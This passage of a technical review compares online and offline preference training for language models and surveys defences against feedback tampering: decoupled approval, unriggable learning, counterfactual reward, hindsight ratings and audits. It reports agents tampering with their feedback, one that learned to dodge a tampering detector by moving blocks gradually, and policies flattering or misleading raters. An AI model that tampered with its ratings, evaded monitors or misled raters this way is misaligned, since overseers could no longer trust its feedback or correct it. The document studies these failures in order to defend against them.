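Lanchantin and colleagues later asked how fresh the outputs need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the policy's latest parameters to the model that writes the outputs. In offline training they never did, so the starting model wrote every output. In online training they did so after every update, and in semi-online training after every 5, 10 or 100 updates. They also tested GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several outputs to the same prompt.

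Each task had its own scorer, which stayed the same throughout. For mathematics, a program compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. For instruction following, a frozen reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the outputs. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, judged here by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
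|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | not reported | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Semi-online training produced nearly all of the gain from online training. In mathematics, outputs from a model up to 100 updates old worked as well as new ones. For instruction following, the researchers found training on outputs that old too unstable.

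Nobody rated the policy's outputs in either study, so none of the measured advantage of online training came from the policy influencing raters. Fresh human judgements might have added to that advantage, but neither study tested this.

### How old labels can guide new outputs

A preference model cannot contain more information about people than the labels it learned from, but it can apply that information to outputs that the labels do not cover. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a chosen output a probability of 0.4, a rejected one 0.1 and all others 0.5. DPO on the single labelled pair can lower its loss while probability moves to the unrated outputs. Suppose a frozen reward model, trained on many other pairs, scores the chosen output 1, the rejected one 0 and the others −1. With a KL penalty of 1, the best policy gives the unrated outputs 13% of the probability. If the reward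 model mistakenly scored them 2, they would get 76%. The benefit of fresh sampling therefore depends on how accurately the reward model scores unfamiliar outputs.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried to separate the effect of the preference model from that of the fresh outputs. They used a large reward model in place of human raters to label the HH-RLHF pairs and to grade the results. For offline DPO, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on those labels. For iterative DPO, they first fitted a separate preference model to the same labels. Then, in each of three rounds, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt, the preference model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on that pair.

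The researchers also built an offline method that uses the preference model without any fresh outputs. An ordinary label records only which output won, so the DPO loss keeps pushing the two apart. The new method replaces the label with a target probability

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where p̂ is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the labelled winner is better, and α is the weight on the original label. If p̂ is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85. The update stops pushing once the policy's own implied preference reaches 85%. Zhang and colleagues call this distillation, because it transfers what one model has learned to another.

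The table shows average win rates against the starting model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers. The 66.8% comes from an iterative run that ranked the fresh answers using the policy's implicit reward instead of a separate model.

| | Stored outputs | Fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Separate preference model | 68.0% | 72.7% |

Distillation closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, and took 42% less training time than iterative DPO. The paper's abstract describes the two methods' performance as comparable, which somewhat overstates this result. The preference model explains much of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO, but fresh outputs still helped when both methods used that model. The comparison is imperfect because distillation uses probabilities, while iterative DPO uses only a winner and a loser. When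 the researchers used probabilities on fresh outputs as well, the win rate rose to 74.3%.

A separate preference model may help because it is harder to overfit. At a size of 1.4 billion parameters, its final layer, which produces the score, has about 2,000 parameters, while the final layer of a DPO policy has about 103 million because it must give a probability to every possible next token. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, DPO memorised them almost perfectly, while the separate model stayed at chance.

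This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that better classification did not lead to better writing, but the two studies measured different things. Tang and colleagues tested policies on a fixed set of pairs. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well each model could find the best and worst of several newly generated answers, an ability that iterative training relies on.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that part of the gap may come from the offline loss itself. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found that online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training on instruction following. They then changed the offline method by regularly replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained, and by limiting how far the probability of any single token could affect the update. With these changes,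 offline training on the same stored data matched online training, provided the stored outputs were already fairly likely under the starting model.

### When the scorer is wrong or out of date

Gao and colleagues attributed most over-optimization to outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from. More labels on familiar outputs may not help. Suppose longer answers are better up to 200 words and worse beyond that, but all the labelled answers are between 50 and 150 words long. A reward model that can represent only a straight-line relationship will learn that longer is better, and only labels on long answers would reveal the mistake. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that if the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited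 fresh outputs.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, show how much the choice of scorer can matter. They fitted a half-billion-parameter "weak teacher" to human labels and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model then measured how often the trained policy's answers beat those of the same model before preference training. On HH-RLHF, the policy won 61.3% of the time when the teacher labelled stored pairs of answers, but only 55.1% when it labelled fresh pairs. Online training with a dedicated reward model of the same size as the teacher raised the rate to 85.3%. The corresponding rates for summaries of Reddit posts were 56.6%, 46.2% and 66.9%.

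Afzali and colleagues attribute the poor online result to the difference between the stored outputs the teacher learned from and the new outputs the policy produces. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the dedicated reward model may have had better training data. The size of the offline advantage is also uncertain, since they report 73.3% in their main results for offline training with models of the same sizes. The paper does not describe either scorer as receiving new labels during training, so the 30-point difference between the two online runs comes from the choice of scorer rather than from fresh human judgement.

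Faulty labels can also make fresh sampling a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment after randomly reversing some labels. With 30% reversed, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%, though distillation beat both with 59.6%. With 45% reversed, offline DPO scored 37.6% and iterative DPO only 11.3%. The iterative policy repeatedly trained on the choices of a preference model that had learned very little, so each round made the policy worse.

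Developers can update a stale scorer without asking people for more ratings. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts the reward model to the policy's current responses during PPO, which sped up training and improved results on a separate test. Some scorers also stay accurate longer than others. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, which used questions with definite answers, the judge's average rewards stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps.

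### What the benchmarks can miss

The mathematics results are weak evidence about work that only people can judge. A program that compares answers with a reference stays accurate however much the policy changes, whereas a reward model can become less accurate. The program also contains no record of human preferences for the policy to exploit.

For instruction following, an AI judge may reward the same features as the scorer used in training. Lanchantin and colleagues noticed that answers grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's preference for length. They corrected for this when choosing which version of the policy to keep, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for length, but neither correction covers other preferences that the judge and scorer may share. Online DPO against Athene-RM-8B alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 62.8%, but accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4%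 to 35.0%, a decline that a developer looking only at AlpacaEval would have missed. Training on both tasks together, each with its own scorer, gave 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500.

The policies in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, apart from the older models that Tang and colleagues used. A stronger policy might find errors in a frozen scorer sooner, or it might need less correction. The evidence indicates that, on common benchmarks, developers can get a large improvement over offline DPO without showing anyone the policy's outputs, but it doesn't establish how close that comes to the best result possible with fresh human judgements.

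### What fresh judgements add

An experiment to measure the value of fresh judgements must let every policy train on fresh outputs and vary only when the labels arrive. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Its "offline RLHF" trains the policy against a frozen reward model fitted to labels on the starting model's outputs, a setup Tang and colleagues would call online. In its "online RLHF", the current policy generates each batch of 64 pairs of outputs for labelling, and both the reward model and the policy are updated after every batch. An intermediate version collects 25,600 labels at a time before training a new reward model and policy.

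The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full online method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. This is the strongest evidence here that fresh judgements add something that fresh sampling does not, and it agrees with theory. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the coverage of a fixed dataset limits how efficiently a method can learn from it. New labels can go to outputs the policy has only recently begun to produce, which the old reward model's training data covers least.

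Fresh labels explain only part of the tenfold saving. The full method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty to choose which outputs to compare, and adds a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal to prevent the eventual collapse seen in earlier online methods. The researchers project that a million labels used this way would match a billion used offline, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

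A more basic limitation is that every label came from a simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues as evidence that periodic updates improve on offline RLHF, but they used no live raters in their own experiment. The reward model's standards could not change, so the benefit of its fresh labels did not depend on any lasting influence on a rater.

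As with the gold models described earlier, the simulator also graded the final policies, so the experiment does not show how much of the saving came from learning what the simulator was meant to reward and how much came from learning its mistakes. With human raters, learning their mistakes would include learning to mislead them.

A test with live raters could separate these effects by training three groups of policies, all starting from the same model and reward model. The first group would keep the reward model frozen. For the second, people would label additional stored outputs, and for the third, they would label the same number of outputs from the current policy. All three groups would train on fresh outputs, and researchers would check the results against answers the raters never saw. If the third group won more approval than the second but was not correct more often, its advantage would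 lie in pleasing the raters.

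## How can fresh ratings be used without rewarding influence over them?

Training rewards influence when the output that sways a rater also receives the higher rating. A developer can avoid this and still collect fresh ratings by carrying out one of the policy's outputs and having a person rate another. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) turns this idea into a training method.

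### How decoupled approval works

At each step, the policy independently samples two actions from the same probabilities. It carries out one of them, a, and submits the other, k, to a supervisor. The supervisor rates how desirable k would be, including its long-term consequences, and the update reinforces only k. In ordinary approval-based training, the supervisor rates the action that the policy carried out.

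Now suppose that some actions corrupt the ratings. Let s be the current situation, δ(s, k) the supervisor's true approval of k, and s′ the situation that action a leads to. Assume that the corruption in s′ adds the same amount, c with subscript s′, to any rating, whichever action the supervisor is rating. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

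The last term splits into a product because the corruption depends on a, which is independent of k. The second factor is zero, as in the earlier derivation for fresh pairs, so the corruption drops out and leaves the update that honest ratings would have produced. If a and k were the same action, the term would not split, and training would reinforce actions for corrupting the ratings.

For example, suppose a policy chooses equally often between a useful action, which deserves a rating of 1, and pressing a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, the useful action receives 1 and the button 10, so the policy learns to press the button. With decoupling, the policy presses the button half the time whichever action the supervisor is rating. Both ratings rise by 5 on average, to 6 for the useful action and 5 for the button, so the policy learns to prefer the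 useful action.

The corruption cancels only on average. Individual ratings in this example range from 0 to 11, and that noise slows learning. The method can't recover information that the corruption destroys. If an action replaced every rating with the same number, no algorithm could learn from the ratings. The supervisor must also know enough to judge an action's long-term consequences in advance.

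### Results in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world described earlier where the distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback. The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The return is the total true reward.

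| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

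The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often.

Most of the improvement over standard training appeared even without decoupling. The standard agent used a form of Q-learning, so the closest comparison is with the two approval agents that also used Q-learning, which tampered at rates of 26% without decoupling and 12% with it. For all the approval agents, each update counted only the approval of a single action and ignored later rewards, so they gained nothing by setting up a future chance to tamper. Without decoupling, they still tampered when their normal route took them past the blocks.

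*MONA* (2025) also combines short-sighted updates with far-sighted approval. In a long conversation, for instance, a developer could have an overseer rate each turn instead of rewarding every turn with the user's final verdict. Early turns would then get no reward for changing the standards the user applies at the end. But short-sighted training does not prevent an output from influencing its own rating, which is the problem decoupling addresses.

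These results come from only two training runs per method. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except under standard reinforcement learning, where they differed by 20. The approval was also simulated by a network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the task with access to the true rewards, so some of the higher return may come from better guidance as well as less tampering. The network had no information about tampering and did not penalize it, which makes the low rates more impressive.

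The penalty for detected tampering failed, although the detector had missed no episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent held out from the detector's training. When the detector's output became part of the reward, a new agent learned to alternate between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, though they warn that an agent might learn to evade it during training.

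### What this would mean for language models

Uesato and colleagues did not train a language model, so applying their result to one is an inference. Suppose a chatbot samples two answers to each message, and the user reads the first and then rates the second. If the first answer puts the user in a generous mood, the second gets a higher rating whatever it contains. Over many messages the effect of this generosity on training cancels out, so training does not reinforce answers for improving the user's mood or making the user more lenient in general.

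But the user has to read the second answer to rate it. If that answer is wrong but convinces the user it is correct, its own rating goes up, and the update reinforces it. Decoupling can't remove this reward, because the corruption depends on the item rated. In the simulated world, by contrast, the supervisor could rate a tampering action without anyone carrying it out.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge a related limit with what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. To see the effect, let c(a, k) be the amount that carrying out a adds to the rating of k. The same algebra shows that the decoupled update follows the corrupted rating

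$$\delta(s,k) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[c(a,k)\big].$$

Suppose pressing the button in the earlier example adds 10 only to ratings of button presses. If the policy presses it with probability q, button presses receive an average rating of 10q, while the useful action still receives 1. Training favours the useful action when q is below 10% and the button when q is above 10%. It therefore helps to start with a policy that rarely tampers, and Uesato and colleagues suspect that guarantees may be possible in such cases.

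Decoupling also leaves the loop described earlier, in which flattery teaches raters to like flattery and their later ratings reinforce it.

Decoupling would add little to side-by-side comparisons, because a rater's general leniency applies to both responses and already cancels out. It matters more for numerical ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and for agents that use tools. If a supervisor rates a proposed command before anyone runs it, the command can't first alter the log that the supervisor reads. But the supervisor has to predict what the command would do, which is harder than inspecting a result, and a misleading explanation of the command could still win approval.

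### A hidden link through the changing policy

Sampling the two actions independently is not always enough. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the rating each action receives. When its policy presses the button often, it also requests ratings of the button often, so its estimate for the button comes mostly from periods when ratings are heavily corrupted. The button then gets a high estimate even though pressing it never affected the query chosen at the same step.

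Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each update in inverse proportion to the query's probability. They ran each version 100 times on a toy problem with one good action and one corrupting one, starting from random estimates. In 98 of the 100 runs, the corrected version ranked the good action higher more than 80% of the time. The version without the correction did so in 15 runs, and the version without decoupling did so in none. The policy-gradient method doesn't need the correction because it keeps no such running estimates.

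A similar mistake could arise when a developer fits a reward model to numerical ratings collected over several weeks. Suppose 10% of answers are flattering in the first week and 50% in the second. Raters give every answer 5 in the first week and, having become more generous, 6 in the second. If both weeks have the same number of answers, the average rating is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 6}{0.6} \approx 5.83 \;\text{ for flattering answers and }\; \frac{0.9 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 6}{1.4} \approx 5.36 \;\text{ for the rest.}$$

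A reward model that ignores the date would learn that flattery adds almost half a point to a rating, although raters didn't favour it in either week. The developer can avoid this by comparing only answers that raters assessed in the same week.

### Learning processes that a policy cannot steer

Decoupled approval changes which output gets credit for a rating. Another approach is to design the process that turns feedback into a reward function so that the policy gains nothing by influencing that process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that such a process might have.

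Let h be the complete history of what an agent did and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after that history. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy π. The agent may learn different things by acting differently, but it cannot push the average result in any direction.

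The process is *uninfluenceable* if the facts about the world determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts. Writing μ for a possible world, this means

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A career brings a reward only if it is the adopted goal, with 10 for banking and 1 for medicine.

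| What the child expects | Property of the process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | Riggable |

A child who knows that the parents disagree can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother even if doing so loses 1 point under either goal, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues show that any riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

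An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess and which colour must win for the agent to be rewarded. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

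In a small grid version of the career example, an agent could ask a parent or walk straight to a pile of money or a stethoscope. In one test, both parents would have said medicine, but an agent that had asked neither gave the two goals equal weight. It therefore avoided asking and took the money, for an apparent reward of 4.9 but a true reward of −0.1. A language model could similarly pick the more lenient of two reviewers, or avoid a question whose answer would make its task harder.

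Ordinary preference training seldom optimises such choices, because each update treats the current scorer as fixed. The two properties matter more when a developer rewards a policy for its results over a whole period in which people are still correcting its goal. They are also hard to achieve in that setting, because, as Armstrong and colleagues concede, a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

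### Learning the intended reward directly

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward that its designer intends. It never observes this reward, and treats ratings as evidence about it. A high rating has no value in itself, so the agent gains nothing from one that it knows is uninformative.

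Suppose a rater approves 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the agent initially gives an answer a 50% chance of being correct, approval raises this to 80%. Suppose also that flattery makes the rater approve 90% of answers, whether or not they are correct. An agent that accounts for this keeps its estimate at 50% when a flattering answer is approved, so flattery gains it nothing. If it wrongly assumes the usual approval rates, its estimate rises to 80%, and flattery appears to work.

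The agent therefore needs an accurate model of how ratings depend on what people want, including ratings that it has distorted. It can't learn this model from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply the model. One proposal assumes that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of the intended task, but this may not hold once an agent has misled them. A wrong model can also make the agent dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

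Direct learning rests on three further assumptions:

- The ratings affect the world only through the agent's own choices.
- They carry information about the intended reward but not about how the world works.
- The intended reward does not depend on the ratings themselves.

Under these assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the ratings is to make them more informative. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could also get information by forcefully interrogating its user.

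### Asking what raters would have said

The other way is to reward the agent according to the feedback people would have given if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, so it could write the function itself. If it must instead maximise what someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on, tampering with the envelope doesn't help it. The same construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

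Everitt and colleagues call this method counterfactual reward. It makes much the same assumptions as direct learning, but applies them to the reward function that people update. The safe policy must also leave people's feedback largely undisturbed, and the agent must be able to predict the feedback they would give under that policy. It can do this if people turn their experience into feedback in the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. The designer then doesn't have to specify how ratings relate to the intended reward. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the safe policy.

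A frozen reward model already approximates this for language models. If people labelled only the reference policy's outputs, the reward model reflects the standards they had before the new policy could influence them. As with other reward models, its scores tend to be unreliable for outputs unlike any that people labelled.

A developer could get closer by hiring people who have rated only the reference policy's outputs and having them judge a small number of outputs from the new policy. The new policy would not have shaped their standards, but its answers could still mislead them, which is also a problem with decoupled approval.

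### When preferences themselves change

Direct learning assumes that what people want stays fixed. If the policy can change what people want, the diagram needs an arrow from the policy's actions to the intended reward. An agent that tries to satisfy people's wishes can then gain by making those wishes easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person an AI system should serve. Serving the person's initial preferences can entrench them, even though it looks safe. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user approves of at the start, including some unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns even if the user would later have questioned them.

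Serving a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps pursuing that goal after he no longer wants it.

If the safe policy is to do nothing, counterfactual reward resembles following the preferences a person would have developed without the system. This avoids freezing the person's initial views, but it also ignores what they learn from the system. Suppose a rater reads an accurate answer from the system, realises that a common medical claim is false, and starts marking down answers that repeat it. A reward based on the ratings they would have given without reading that answer would still favour the false claim.

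One option that Carroll and colleagues propose is to permit influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would judge the results at least as good as having no system. This rule is safe but often forbids everything. In their earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, Bob's original self wants the system never to show them and his converted self wants it always to show them, so only doing nothing satisfies both.

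Each of the eight options allows undesirable influence or is too cautious in at least one of the examples. This weakens any claim that a training method protects people's "true" preferences, but it matters less for tasks with checkable answers. If raters become better at spotting false statements, a developer can welcome the change without deciding which version of a rater should have the most authority.

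### Practical measures and the paths they cut

Developers can cut some of these paths without a new learning algorithm. Each measure in the table leaves at least one route open.

| Measure | Path it cuts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Raters label only another model's outputs | From the policy's outputs to any rater | Persuasive habits in the other model's outputs |
| New raters in each round | From early outputs, through standards, to later labels | An output's effect on its own rating |
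| Rating after the outcome is known | From an output, through false expectations, to its rating | Changes in standards, and outcomes that raters never learn |
| Audit labels kept out of training | None | Every path, though the audit can reveal its effects |

Having raters label another model's outputs gives the strongest separation but loses the benefit of fresh labels described earlier. Exchanging raters between two policies in training gives weaker separation, because if both policies flatter raters, they could shift the raters' standards in the same direction.

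Replacing raters between rounds keeps the labels fresh and limits the model's lasting effects on raters' standards. It works best when nearly all the raters are replaced. Suppose earlier exposure makes returning raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 58% of the time, while new raters choose it 50% of the time. If a quarter of the labels come from returning raters, the overall rate is 52%. If these are the only two answers and they start out equally likely, training with a KL penalty of 0.1 would still raise the flattering answer's share from 50% to 69%. If every label came from returning raters, the share would reach 96%.

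Replacing raters can also lose useful knowledge, because experienced raters may have learned to recognise misleading patterns in a policy's outputs that new raters must discover for themselves. It may not remove the policy's earlier influence, which can remain in labels from previous rounds or in written guidelines that experienced raters helped to revise. One compromise is to have experienced raters describe known errors to the new ones without sharing their own judgements.

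Decoupling does not prevent an output from misleading a rater about its own merit. Giving the rater better information addresses this problem. *RLHS* tests one version of this approach, in which raters learn the outcome of advice before they judge it. A chatbot that could see the features of three products advised a simulated customer who could not. A separate model then simulated what happened after the customer's decision. This model did not see the chatbot's answers, so a false claim that a television had 8K resolution could not change the television in the simulation.

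The study then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Both were trained with DPO on judgements from a simulated rater, one on immediate judgements and the other on judgements made with hindsight. People chose whether to buy, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met a set requirement, and rated the chatbot again. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

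| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one led people into much worse purchases. This is good evidence that feedback given in hindsight can expose misleading advice and that training on it helps, at least when a simple fact shows whether the advice was good. But the training used no live raters. People who bought nothing also received no new information before their second rating, so that rating could not show whether a chatbot had wrongly put them off a good product. And when the results of advice take years to appear, developers have to rely on a simulation that may be wrong.

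Audit labels show whether the other measures are working. A developer can set aside some of the policy's outputs, have experts check them thoroughly, and never use the results to train the policy or its reward model. It is a warning sign if ordinary raters' approval rises while the experts find no more correct answers than before.

The audit is less useful if the developer keeps training policies until one passes. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of policies that mislead raters. If the developer trains up to ten such policies and deploys the first to pass, the chance of deploying one that misleads raters is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the audit's errors are independent. After a failed audit, the developer should therefore look for the cause and use new items in the next audit.
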